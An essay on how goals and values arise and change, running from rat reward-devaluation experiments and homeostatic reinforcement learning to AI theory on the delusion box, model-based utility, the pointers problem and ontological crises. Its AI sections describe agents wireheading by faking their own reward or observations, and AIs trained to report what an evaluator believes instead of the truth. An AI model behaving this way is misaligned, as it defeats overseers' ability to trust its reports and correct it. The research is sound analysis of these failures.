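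A pure habit would have continued, because it contains no record of what the reward was. Burton and Balleine (2022) write in *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* that habits form over long training and that changes in hunger affect them directly. So if a rat presses less when full, this doesn't show that it was pressing for food. To show that, the rat has to respond to a change in the value of that particular food.

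### Pressing that waits for a taste

When rats have learned to press a lever for food while hungry, becoming full does not immediately reduce their goal-directed pressing. They press less only after eating that food while full and finding out how little they now enjoy it. Psychologists call this discovery incentive learning. Burton and Balleine report the same delay for thirst, warmth, sex and drugs.

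The psychologist Robert Rescorla disputed that the extra taste was necessary. He trained rats to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another, then made them ill once after they ate one of the foods. Afterwards, they less often performed the action that had produced that food, although they had not tasted it since.

Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, suspected that the effect of devaluing a reward on an action depended on how close the action was to the reward. They trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, and rewarded the sequence with sugar solution for a single session. Half the rats received lithium chloride, which made them ill, immediately afterwards. The others received it six hours later, too late for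 them to associate the illness with the sugar. In an unrewarded test the next day, the rats that had become ill immediately performed the final action less than the others, but the first action just as much. In another experiment, letting some rats taste the sugar again before the test reduced the first action but had no effect on the final one.

The rats behaved as if the sugar were bad when they had one action left to perform, but as if it were still good when they had two left. This is hard to explain if a single value for sugar guides everything the rat does. Balleine and colleagues propose that two processes are involved. Behaviour close to the reward depends on learned signals, which respond quickly to a change in value, while behaviour further back depends on what the rat remembers of consuming the reward.

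### The salt lever

A learned signal of this kind, which predicts an event whatever the animal does, is called a Pavlovian cue. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) used a cue for something rats find revolting. Whenever a certain metal lever slid out of the wall with its own sound, a tube squirted salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater, into the rat's mouth. Another lever predicted sugar, and a third predicted nothing. The rats learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

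After at least fifty pairings, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the brain's signals of salt deficiency. The rats had never been in this state. The next day the salt lever slid out, but no salt came with it. The first time it appeared, the rats went straight to it, sniffed it and gnawed it, and they pushed it down more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They treated the sugar lever as before and still ignored the third one. They did not taste the salt again until later that day, and most of their facial reactions were now those of a rat enjoying its food. Once their sodium had returned to normal, the lever lost much of its attraction, although they had not tasted the strong salt solution in the meantime. This part of the study included only twelve rats, but nearly all of them changed in this way.

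A learning system that stores a value for each cue would not have behaved like this. A standard rule moves the stored value $V$ part of the way towards the reward $r$ that follows the cue:

$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,(r - V)$$

Suppose the salt is worth −10 and $\alpha$, the size of each adjustment, is 0.1. Fifty pairings take $V$ from 0 to about −9.95. The injections do not change $V$, because the rule does not refer to the body, so the rat should back away when the lever next appears. Even if the rat then tasted the salt each time and found it worth +10, it would need seven tastes to bring $V$ above zero, whereas the real rats needed none.

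Researchers call this kind of rule model-free because it keeps no record of what follows what. *Binary Theorizing Does Not Account for Action Control* explains that a model-based learner does keep such a record, along with a value for each end result. The paper also criticizes the lack of a coherent theory of how the two kinds of learning interact. But a model-based learner's record doesn't help if the value attached to the end result is out of date. A rat that remembered "this lever means salt" and "salt is worth −10" would still back away. Robinson and Berridge conclude that their rats remembered the taste itself and re-evaluated it in their current bodily state. So the change in significance required a small world model, in which the lever predicted that taste.

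They describe the fresh evaluation with a formula from Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*. Leaving out later rewards, it is

$$\tilde V = r + \log \kappa$$

where $r$ is now the learned value and $\kappa$ is a positive number that depends on the state of the body. In the state in which the rat was trained, $\kappa$ is 1 and the learned value stands. A large enough $\kappa$ makes a negative value positive, which multiplying $r$ by $\kappa$ could never do. The formula describes the reversal without predicting it, because nothing fixes $\kappa$ in advance. It must also apply only to salt. If it raised the value of everything, the lever that predicted nothing would have become attractive too.

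The rats' enthusiasm for the lever was not goal-directed in Dickinson's sense, because pushing it had never caused anything and the rats had no reason to think it did. Robinson and Berridge acknowledge earlier reports that rats with a new appetite for salt do not work harder for it until they have tasted it in that state. They think their result depended on a distinctive cue that could itself become attractive. An event's significance can therefore change at once while the animal's deliberate actions still follow the event's old value.

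### Distance from a set point

A theory of bodily need could replace the unexplained $\kappa$. The computational neuroscientists Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, offer one. They assume that each quantity the body regulates, such as water, glucose or temperature, has an ideal level, its set point. Drive is the distance of the body's present state $H$ from the set points $h^*_i$:

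$$D(H) = \Big(\sum_i |h^*_i - h_i|^{\,n}\Big)^{1/m}$$

If an outcome changes the bodily levels by $K$, its reward is the resulting fall in drive:

$$r(H,K) = D(H) - D(H+K)$$

Suppose an animal's water level has a set point of 100, and a drink adds 20 units. Drive is the distance between the water level and 100 when $m = n = 1$, and the square of that distance when $n = 4$ and $m = 2$.

| Level before the drink | Distance before and after | Reward, simple distance | Reward, squared distance |
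|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80, then 60 | +20 | +2,800 |
| 60 | 40, then 20 | +20 | +1,200 |
| 90 | 10, then 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0, then 20 | −20 | −400 |

With simple distance, the drink is worth no more to a parched animal than to a moderately thirsty one, which is wrong. Keramati and Gutkin avoid this by requiring $n > m > 1$, as in the last column. This requirement also makes the needs compete. If the animal at 60 is also 80 units short of food, the same drink is worth about 184 instead of 1,200. Real animals show similar effects. For example, hunger suppresses sexual behaviour, and a calcium shortage reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

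Psychologists had long objected to defining reward as relief from need, because animals often act before they need anything. Alcohol lowers a rat's temperature, but when experimenters gave a cue before each daily injection, the drop shrank over eight days. On the ninth day they gave the cue without the alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal. The rats were not cold when the cue came, so their response must have depended on what the cue predicted. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent also learns to warm up at the cue, because warming up early keeps its temperature closer to its set point over the whole day.

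They also prove that seeking reward and staying close to the set point come to the same thing, provided that the agent discounts later rewards, again by a factor $\gamma$ at each step. Let $D_t$ be the drive at step $t$, and suppose that the animal reaches its set point at step $w$, so that $D_w = 0$. The total reward is then

$$\sum_{t=0}^{w-1}\gamma^t\,(D_t - D_{t+1}) \;=\; D_0 - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{w-1}\gamma^t D_{t+1}$$

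The starting drive $D_0$ is fixed, so when $\gamma$ is less than 1, the total can increase only if the sum of later drives falls. When $\gamma$ equals 1, that sum drops out and the route no longer affects the total. An animal that went straight from 60 to 100 would collect 40 in all, as would one that nearly died of thirst on the way.

The body takes time to absorb a drink, but animals find drinking rewarding at once. Keramati and Gutkin therefore suppose that the brain estimates the benefit from the taste. This explains why thirsty animals in one experiment would peck a key for water in the mouth but not for water that went through a tube into the stomach. It would also explain why rats like saccharin, which tastes nourishing but isn't. Food and drink therefore matter to the animal because of the relief it expects from them, even when that expectation is wrong.

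The equations also apply to salt, which moves a rat with normal sodium away from its set point and a depleted rat closer to it. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* uses this to model how responses to salt depend on both taste and need. But defining reward this way doesn't by itself explain the sudden approach to the lever, because an agent that only stored its past rewards would have stored fifty bad experiences. To want the lever on sight, an agent must predict what it is about to receive and use its current state to work out how much its drive would fall. Keramati and Gutkin also describe an agent of this kind.

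### Where concerns come from

Set points do not explain why a friend's arrival or a failed exam matters to someone. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that their theory covers only rewards that the body regulates, not company or novelty. Appraisal theories of emotion, which the psychologists Magda Arnold and Richard Lazarus developed from the 1960s onwards, have a wider scope. Their central idea is that an event gets its emotional meaning from a judgement, often quick and unnoticed, of how it bears on a person's present concerns.

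*A computational model of affects* (Turkia, 2008) describes a version that a computer can run. Its agent judges whether an event helps or harms its needs and compares the event with what it expected. A mouse that finds an empty dish is disappointed if it expected cheese and relieved if it expected poison. The agent pities another agent's misfortune if that agent has done it more good than harm, and gloats if that agent has done it more harm than good. It stops fearing a threat once it thinks of an action that would avert the threat, even before it acts.

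So the same event can have very different significance, depending on what the agent expects, remembers and is able to do. But Turkia gives the agent preset goals, survival and reproduction, and a utility function that evolution has fixed, so the concerns behind its appraisals stay the same. Separating appraisals from concerns in this way is reasonable, though it leaves the origin of the concerns to biology.

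Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, look for that origin in what an organism is doing now rather than in its evolutionary past. Unlike a rock, an organism has to keep taking in energy and rebuilding its own parts to last. Those parts depend on one another. The heart's function is to pump blood because the liver, the lungs and the rest of the body need it to do so at a suitable rate. Things can therefore go well or badly for an organism by a standard that comes from its own organisation. This standard varies with the organism's condition. Someone who has not breathed for two minutes needs to breathe faster, and someone who drank plenty on a cool day needs less water for the next few hours.

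Barandiaran and Rama extend this to behaviour. Each time an animal repeats a habit, it strengthens the nerves and muscles that make the habit easier to repeat, so habits also maintain themselves. They do not think that a single habit amounts to a subject with norms of its own, but a large web of habits that support one another can thrive or fall apart, and events can matter because they affect the web. A stiff finger can matter to a pianist because much of the pianist's life depends on that finger, even though the stiffness threatens none of the pianist's set points. In this web, a goal is a temporary state that the animal's movements tend towards, and it can be a means to other goals.

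This would give appraisal theory the source of concerns that it lacks, and it covers more than food and water. But a need doesn't automatically become a concern. Burton and Balleine describe young rats that ate too little the first time they were short of food, and rat pups that didn't look for food at all unless they had previously eaten while deprived. Thirsty pups likewise didn't look for water unless they had previously drunk while deprived. Conversely, rats pursue saccharin although it does nothing to sustain them. We can use self-maintenance to judge whether an animal is doing well, but to predict what it will pursue, we also have to know what it has learned and what seems nourishing to its senses but isn't.

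### How one goal prevails over others

A person giving a talk wants to finish on time, make eye contact and avoid saying anything stupid, and may also be hungry. The psychologist Amitai Shenhav used this example in a talk that Hadi (2026) wrote up in *The Affective Gradient Hypothesis (Amitai Shenhav)*. Shenhav complained that no one has explained which of these goals directs behaviour at a given moment. Laboratory experiments hide the problem because the experimenter chooses the goal. If some part of the mind chooses the goal, we still have to explain how that part chooses.

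Shenhav's affective gradient hypothesis proposes that nothing chooses between a person's goals. Affect means how good or bad something feels, including the faint feelings that accompany everything a person perceives. At any moment, a person represents a few possible outcomes, how each would feel, and which of the available actions would make it more likely. Behaviour then moves towards what the person expects to feel better and away from what they expect to feel worse. "Finishing on time" describes where the speaker's behaviour is heading, and the brain need not have selected it first. One goal prevails over another when the expected feelings connected with it influence behaviour more strongly. Since all these influences are feelings, no separate process has to compare them.

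Some of the strongest motives for doing something come from how bad the alternative would be. Speakers do not keep deciding to stay until the end of their talk, but if a phone buzzes and a speaker thinks of walking out, the idea immediately feels terrible. Shenhav's group calls these sudden drops in how an option feels "affective cliffs". One of his students asked people to list their goals for the coming day and say what they expected to happen if they did or did not complete each one. The expected harm of leaving a goal undone was a better predictor of whether people pursued it than the expected benefit of completing it. The hypothesis can explain this result, but so can the possibility that people exaggerate how bad it would be not to do something they already intend to do.

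Rosa Cao, in the audience, asked whether a reinforcement-learning researcher couldn't just say that the goal is to maximise affect. Shenhav partly agreed, but replied that reinforcement learning usually requires knowing the values of all possible actions in advance, whereas his account needs only a few outcomes currently in view. This changes how the agent finds an action, but it doesn't answer Cao's point, because the agent still tries to increase one quantity. Another listener, Eli Sennesh, identified a clearer difference from Keramati and Gutkin. Feelings can get better or worse, but no level of feeling is set in advance as the ideal, so affect has nothing like the set point of 100.

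Shenhav also predicts that the same representation of an outcome drives both reflexive responses to cues and deliberate action. The rat experiments fit this prediction poorly. When their state changes, rats respond differently to a cue at once, but often keep working for a reward until they have tasted it in the new state. Shenhav could say that they still expect the old feeling from the work because they haven't yet had the new one. But then the feeling a rat expects from the same food would depend on whether it is responding to a cue or working for the food, which would make his account less simple.

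### Set points as a utility function

A defender of fixed utility functions can easily reply to Keramati and Gutkin that if the set points never move, the function $U(H) = -D(H)$ doesn't change either. If $D$ is the simple distance from a set point of 100, the utility is 0 at a water level of 100, −20 at 80 and −40 at 60. The reward for a drink is the difference between two of these numbers. On this view, the drink's value changes only because the drink is a means, just as a train ticket's value depends on where its owner is.

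The reply is correct. This function has only a few parameters and could turn out to be wrong, unlike a rewriting that can fit any behaviour by adding detail to the outcomes. For example, Keramati and Gutkin predict that a drink's value rises and then falls as the drink gets larger, because a large enough drink overshoots the set point. Older models that multiply the drink's size by the animal's thirst predict that the value keeps rising.

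The salt experiment shows that neither the lever nor the taste of salt had a fixed value, but it is not evidence against a fixed utility function over bodily states. A rat that always preferred the same sodium level, and remembered which taste the lever predicted, would have behaved just as Robinson and Berridge's rats did. The rats that performed two actions for sugar are harder to explain this way. A single function gives the sugar one value at a time, so it can explain their behaviour only if their beliefs about the sugar changed between the two actions.

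It can also be unclear which function an animal has. To model overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus $T$ to the reward for very tasty food. If drive is squared distance from the set point, a bonus $T$ for food worth $K$ units has the same effect as raising the set point by $T/(2K)$, or as making the animal underestimate its own level by that amount. For example, a bonus of 400 for food worth 20 units is equivalent to a shift of 10 units. An animal that loves the taste will therefore eat as much of this food as one whose set point is 110 instead of 100, or one that underestimates its level by 10 units.

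The defender's reply also relies on set points staying fixed. Keramati and Gutkin say that this is an assumption, and suggest that set points that adapt to experience could explain drug tolerance, addiction and obesity. Suppose that months of taking a drug raise a set point from 100 to 120, so that a level of 100, which used to be ideal, is now 20 units short. The defender can still write one function for both periods by including the set point in the description of the outcome. But the drive formula then gives 0 both for a level of 100 before the change and for a level of 120 after it, so an animal with a reliable supply of the drug would have no reason to avoid becoming addicted. As with the mouse that might skip breakfast, the animal's choices within each period can't show whether that is right.

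Some physiologists doubt that the body has set points. A steady weight may only be the level at which the influences that raise it balance those that lower it. Keramati and Gutkin answer that one can always write an energy function for a system that settles this way, with its lowest point where the influences balance, and that this function is equivalent to the drive in their model. But some of those influences lie outside the animal, so a richer supply of food could move the balance, and the utility function with it, before anything in the animal's brain had changed.

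## Goals defined in terms of the agent's own world model

An animal cannot respond to a change of that kind until its brain registers it. Similarly, any agent that chooses between actions by comparing their results is comparing the results its world model predicts, so it can prefer one to another only if the model represents a difference between them.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) gives the example of a self-driving car. The car's model includes roads, traffic signals, cyclists and pedestrians, so it can plan a quick and safe route to its passenger's office. The model doesn't include the rooms inside the office, the documents people work on there or the customers those documents are for. The car can therefore prefer arriving at 8:50 to arriving at 9:10, but it cannot have a goal about whether the passenger makes a meeting.

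According to *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026), an agent can aim steadily at a hidden quantity only if it can construct an approximate sufficient statistic for that quantity. This is a summary of the agent's observations that keeps almost everything they reveal about the quantity. The animal that could not tell poisonous berries from sweet ones had no such summary for poison.

### The delusion box

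A goal can concern what an agent observes or what it believes is in its environment. One mouse might want to see cheese, and another might want there to be cheese in the dish. The two mice usually behave alike, because the easiest way to see cheese is to find some. They behave differently once they can control what reaches their eyes.

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes a hypothetical device, called a delusion box, that gives an agent control over its own observations. Everything the environment sends to the agent passes through the box, and the agent can program the box to replace any observation with another. A simulated mouse could program it to show a full dish wherever the mouse goes.

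A reinforcement-learning agent tries to maximise a reward, here between 0 and 1, that arrives as part of its observations. It can therefore program the box to show a reward of 1 forever. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent gives to the box being real, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if the box is real but it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least $p$ per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most $p\bar r + (1-p)$, where the second term generously assumes a perfect reward if there is no box. The agent will use the box, at the latest, when

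$$p > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 will switch the box on once it is more than two-thirds sure that the box is real. An agent that expects 0.9 has to be about 91% sure, but it can become that sure by exploring.

Ring and Orseau also consider an agent that achieves its goal when certain observations appear, and one that scores points for predicting its next observation. The first will use the box to feed itself those observations, and the second will use it to make its observations constant. Both then stop observing the world, whereas the reward-seeker can fake its reward and keep watching everything else. Only a knowledge-seeking agent will not keep using the box, because it learns nothing from observations it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau argue for most of these results but do not prove them rigorously.

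### Scoring the model instead of the view

Hibbard noticed that his motives work differently from those of the agents that use the box. When he can't see or hear his dogs, he concludes that they are resting in the kitchen and judges that they are reasonably happy. A film on television changes what he sees but updates only his model of make-believe worlds.

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes building artificial agents in the same way. The agent first learns a model $q$ of its environment from its history $h$ of actions and observations. It then scores what the model implies about the environment, including the parts it cannot see:

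$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h,z)$$

Here $z$ is one possible history of the model's hidden states, and $u_q$ is the score for that history. Suppose a mouse scores 1 if the dish contains cheese and 0 otherwise. It sees a full dish but remembers programming the box to display one. Its model gives the real dish only a 10% chance of being full, so its utility is 0.1. The mouse's own history has to include its actions as well as its observations, because the fake dish looks exactly like a real one.

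In one of Hibbard's examples, the agent can observe a switch that is set at random every four steps. The agent scores 1 whenever its last action matched the current setting. If it watches the switch, it can predict the setting on three steps out of four and has to guess on the other, so it averages (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it uses a delusion box to replace its observations with false ones, it has to guess every time and averages 0.5, so it chooses not to use the box.

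Hibbard acknowledges that two such examples don't prove that model-based agents would never delude themselves. The agent protects its view of the switch only because the switch is partly random. In a completely predictable environment, an agent that had learned the right model would lose nothing by blinding itself. This seems harmless in itself, since the agent would still be pursuing the real switch setting. The danger is that its model might be wrong and it could no longer find out.

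Basing utility on a model removes the incentive to fake observations, but a wrong model can still do damage, even without a delusion box. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, imagines mistaking a pistol on the table for a hair dryer and shooting himself in the head while trying to dry his hair.

### Stating a goal before the model exists

A designer usually has to state an agent's goal before the agent has learned the model the goal will apply to. Hibbard distinguishes three cases by how much the designer knows about the environment.

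When the designer knows the environment completely, as in chess, they can build the model into the program from the start and then write the utility function directly in terms of the model's states, such as "the opposing king is in checkmate".

Most real environments are only partly known. The designer knows that the world contains people, businesses and crops, but cannot write down in advance how a learning agent will represent them. The designer therefore has to describe them, for example with a name, an address and some photographs, and the agent looks for something in its learned model that fits. Hibbard's example is a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The agent has to work out which parts of its model represent John Smith and his health. If nothing fits the description, the agent fails or keeps exploring to find a match. If several things fit, the goal is ambiguous.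 Hibbard thinks that people also learn a model of the world and then attach their motives to parts of it, such as their mothers, and that these attachments can change as they keep learning.

A designer who knows nothing about the environment cannot write a model-based utility function, because they have no idea what to describe. Hibbard argues that using reward to let the environment tell the agent what to do also requires knowing a great deal about the environment, because the designer must know that its instructions will be good. A goal stated in terms of observations is no easier to specify, since the designer would have to know which observations were good signs.

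### The pointers problem

Descriptions work best for things that people can photograph or measure. But many of the things people care about most are latent variables, quantities in their world model that they infer and never observe directly. In *The Pointers Problem*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth (2020) points out that someone can want a friend who went missing ten years ago to be living happily, and never find out whether the friend is. People can also pay to have their names engraved on a plaque on a spacecraft, and they care whether the names are really there, although they might never find out.

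Someone who wants a friend to be happy would not be satisfied by a false belief that the friend is happy. Yet their goal refers to "happiness" as their own model represents it, not to the world's complete physical state, since people cared about each other's happiness long before they knew of quantum fields. They can get what they want only if something in the world corresponds to that variable in their model. Wentworth asks what an AI should do for someone who wants ghosts to be happy if there are no ghosts. He calls the question of what a model's variables correspond to, in the world or in another agent's model, the pointers problem.

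An AI that tries to avoid the problem by asking people to judge what they can see may learn the wrong goal. Wentworth imagines an AI that asks people to rank possible worlds based on pictures of them. Some of these worlds contain a genocide, but few of the pictures show it, so people rank those worlds about as high as peaceful ones. The AI may then infer that people object to mass killings only when the killings are publicized. It would have learned a goal about what people observe, and an agent that pursued this goal would be operating a delusion box on their behalf.

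If an AI that helps someone uses that person's world model, it inherits the person's mistakes and may predict badly. But if it uses a better model of its own, that model may not include the variables the person cares about.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when this second difficulty cannot arise. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each agent has a latent variable that fully explains the connection between the observations, so an agent who knows the variable learns nothing more about $X_2$ from $X_1$. Alice's variable is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever such variable Bob has, if and only if each observation alone determines hers. Wentworth and Lorell call Alice's variable a natural latent when it meets this condition.

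The condition is sufficient because Bob's variable accounts for all the information that the two observations share, and anything Alice can read from either observation is shared. It is also necessary because Alice's variable has to be a function of Bob's whether he uses $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his latent variable. He could use either, since each trivially explains its own connection with the other.

Temperature should survive translation between quite different models. In a gas at equilibrium, any sizeable region gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature, and once someone knows the temperature, the detailed motion in one region gives almost no information about the motion in a distant one. These conditions hold only approximately, but the theorem tolerates small errors. A friend's happiness is a harder case, because people sometimes smile when they are miserable, so a face alone doesn't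 determine happiness. If the friend's face and tone of voice each revealed it, any agent that predicted both well in the required way would have an equivalent variable. Since they don't, the guarantee is weaker. For some pairs of observations, no natural latent exists.

Theorems that extract a world model from an agent's policy do not avoid the problem. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that the extracted model is still expressed in some set of variables, and it may not be clear whose variables they are.

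Even if an AI and a person share all their variables, training may teach the AI to report the wrong one. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) makes this assumption and asks whether developers can train an AI to report honestly on things that the developers cannot observe. In one of its examples, an engineer trains an AI to say whether pieces of code are correct, and labels every piece correctly. The AI could learn to report whether the code is correct, or whether the engineer would think it is. Both policies get full marks in training, but they later give different answers about code whose flaws are too subtle for the engineer to notice.

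Friedl and colleagues prove that a training method cannot guarantee an honest agent if the evaluator would make mistakes in any situation outside training and the method doesn't favour some fully capable agents over others. If the AI can learn to predict mistakes that the evaluator makes during training, every fully capable agent will report the evaluator's opinion. The result concerns training that depends only on the AI's behaviour, so a method that examined its internal beliefs might do better.

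### When a better model lacks the goal's terms

This kind of mismatch can also arise within a single agent when it replaces its model with a better one. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that knows only classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its utility function defines temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear in the basic description at all. It cannot plan until it works out what its goal means in the new terms. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of states or things that a model contains.

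The agent could avoid the crisis if its goal concerned only its observations, which remain the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this solution because designers care about the environment, and an agent that cares about a signal may manipulate it. He instead looks for a way to translate the goal.

His procedure applies to models with finitely many hidden states. For each action $x$, a matrix $T^x$ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other, and a matrix $A$ gives the probability of each observation in each state. A map $\phi$ assigns to each state $s$ of the new model a probability distribution over the states $o$ of the old one. The agent values a new state at the average utility of the old states to which it corresponds:

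$$U_1(s) = \sum_o \phi(o \mid s)\, U_0(o)$$

A good map lets each model stand in for the other. To check this, the agent translates a new state into old terms, uses the old model to predict the result of an action, and translates the prediction back with a second map $\psi$. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should lead the agent to expect the same observations. With subscripts 0 and 1 for the old and new models, the agent chooses the maps that minimise

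$$\sum_x \big[D(T_1^x \,\|\, \psi T_0^x \phi) + D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x \psi)\big] + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\psi)$$

where $D$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence summed over states, measures how badly one set of probabilities approximates another.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see when it is at either end. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. In the best map his program found, the new ends correspond to the old ends, the second position to the old second, and the fourth to the old third. The middle position corresponds to the old second with probability 0.503 and to the old third with probability 0.496. The right-hand end keeps its utility of 1 and every other position gets 0, as common sense suggests.

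The goal was easy to translate because both models have exactly one right-hand end. If the agent had instead wanted to stand in the old third position, the new fourth position would have a utility of 1 and the middle one about 0.5.

A smaller example clarifies what such a number means. A mouse's old model has two states, "food in the dish" with a utility of 1 and "no food" with a utility of 0. Its new model has a third state, in which the dish holds a dry rind, and the map links this state equally to both old ones.

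| New state | Matches "food" | Matches "no food" | New utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh cheese | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Empty dish | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Dry rind | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 |

The mouse will now take a certain rind over a 40% chance of cheese, because it gives the rind a utility of 0.5. That number comes from how closely the new state's behaviour resembles that of each old state. It doesn't reflect uncertainty about what is in the dish, and the mouse's old goal didn't make a rind half as good as cheese. If the mouse wanted food for its nourishment and a rind supplied hardly any, a utility of 0.1 would be more sensible, and the mouse should gamble on the cheese. De Blanc's procedure can't find that answer, because it chooses the map without using the utility function.

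The matching procedure can even reverse a goal. Suppose an agent wants its names to be on the spacecraft's plaque, and both its old and new models contain two states, "names on" and "names off", that never change and don't affect anything the agent observes. Matching "on" with "off" gives the same perfect score as matching "on" with "on", because the procedure deliberately ignores the states' labels. Only a further connection, such as a photograph of the finished plaque, could settle which match is correct.

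De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. His program started with a random map and improved it step by step. It settled on several solutions, and he reports the best of ten runs. The method is too slow for large models, and he leaves open what to do if the agent's senses change or its model is continuous. He also suggests studying how people reinterpret their values when their picture of the world changes.

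### Whether a goal survives a change of model

De Blanc's formula suggests that a goal can remain constant while only its translation changes. If the agent's current model is $M$ and $\phi_M$ maps its states to those of the original model, then

$$U(s,M) = \mathbb{E}\big[U_0(\phi_M(s))\big]$$

This is a context-dependent utility function whose context is the model, but that doesn't mean the agent's values vary, because $U_0$ never changes.

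A reviewer of *The Pointers Problem* proposes a way to make such an agent work. The agent's goal is stated in a fixed, coarse model, and every more detailed theory the agent considers must come with a map to that model, so the agent doesn't have to look for a map after the crisis has begun. The coarse model leaves many of its probabilities open, so that very different worlds can fit it. But the agent can never take seriously a theory that doesn't fit the coarse model.

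In *Conditionalism and Goal Interpretation*, which lists ChatGPT 5.2 as a co-author, David McFadzean (2025) argues that there is no constant goal to translate. An agent evaluates its model's descriptions of possible futures, and a better model generates different descriptions, with finer categories and newly discovered causes. The original goal doesn't specify how to treat these, because nobody knew about them when it was stated, so the agent has to reinterpret the goal. *Conditionalism & Goal Interpretation* (2025), a less technical account of the same argument, uses the example of curing cancer. In 1950 cancer seemed to be a single disease, but researchers later found hundreds of distinct genetic and cellular failures, so "cure" no longer had a single meaning.

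The example is a weaker objection than it seems. A doctor in 1950 who wanted patients to stop dying of tumours could recognise a modern treatment for one kind of breast cancer as a partial success without understanding how it works. The goal now has many parts, but the doctor could still judge success by whether fewer patients die of tumours.

According to the less technical account, the meaning of a goal can remain unsettled even after the agent's model stops changing, because a model that predicts accurately what will happen still doesn't determine which outcomes count. In the plaque example, the two ways of matching the plaque's states make identical predictions but give the agent opposite goals.

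But McFadzean concedes that additional structure, such as a privileged ontology or an anchor outside the agent, can keep a goal's meaning stable. The reviewer's coarse model is a privileged ontology. So McFadzean's argument shows only that learning alone doesn't guarantee a stable goal, which is a much weaker claim than that fixed goals collapse. Many agents don't rely on learning alone. For example, when a rat is short of sodium, its body determines how salt tastes to it, whatever the rat has come to believe about levers.

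Hibbard proves that an agent will not rewrite its own utility function if it discounts later utility at a constant rate, nothing in the environment can read or alter its program, and it changes itself only for a strict improvement. Another policy could be strictly better only if it made a better choice at some later point, judged by the agent's current utility function. But the agent's current policy already makes the best choice at every point by that measure, so switching cannot be a strict improvement.

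This proof shows that the formula is preserved, but what the formula refers to can still change. An agent could keep the goal "John Smith is healthy" word for word and still act differently after learning that health includes more than the absence of disease. Hibbard allows for this when he says that a goal's description can come to match a different part of the model.

An agent might also reinterpret its goal by thinking about it, without learning anything new about the world. The AI that the engineer trained might consider whether its goal is correct code or the engineer's agreement, and either answer would fit everything it has done so far. The AI is discovering its goal if something inside it already favours one answer, and at least partly choosing its goal if nothing does.

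It makes sense to say that de Blanc's temperature-keeping agent keeps the same goal and only translates it differently, because quantum physics still has to predict what thermometers read, and any region of the gas can show whether the agent has succeeded. By contrast, someone who wants ghosts to be happy and then stops believing in them might keep tending the family graves for the sake of living relatives, or might stop caring about the graves. The old goal is compatible with both responses, so either one adds something to it.

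## Accounts that do not separate beliefs from goals

A belief in ghosts and a wish for the ghosts to be happy seem to be different states of mind, and someone who loses the belief may or may not lose the wish. Philosophers usually trace this division to Hume. On the Humean view, people act because they have a belief about how things are and a desire about how things should be, and neither determines the other. Decision theory makes the same division by separating probabilities from utilities.

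*Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (Sobel and Copp, 2001) discusses an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man's list has butter on it and he buys margarine, he has made a mistake in his shopping. If the detective writes "butter" when the man buys margarine, the detective should correct his own list. Desires are like the shopper's list because people try to make the world fit them, while beliefs are like the detective's list because people should change them to fit the world. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit.

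A single state can have either direction of fit, depending on what an agent does with it. *Direction of Fit* describes a robot that shook people's hands and had a prior expectation about the handshake. One parameter set how far the robot revised this expectation when the person's hand moved differently. At a low setting, the robot did not revise the expectation, which worked like a desire, and its handshake was firm and forceful. At a high setting, the robot revised the expectation completely, so it worked like a belief, and the handshake was weak.

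Some philosophers have tried to reduce desires to beliefs by proposing that to want something is to believe that it is good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), David Lewis showed that one version of this proposal conflicts with decision theory. Suppose Nora wants to go to a meeting exactly as strongly as she believes going would be good. She gives "I will go" and "going would be good" a probability of 1/2 each and considers them independent. A reliable friend then tells her that at least one of them is true. This rules out one of four equally likely cases, so her belief that going would be good rises to 2/3. But in decision theory, how much she wants to go depends only on the cases in which she goes, and her friend has not ruled out any of those. Going is still good in half of them, so her desire stays at 1/2 and no longer equals her belief.

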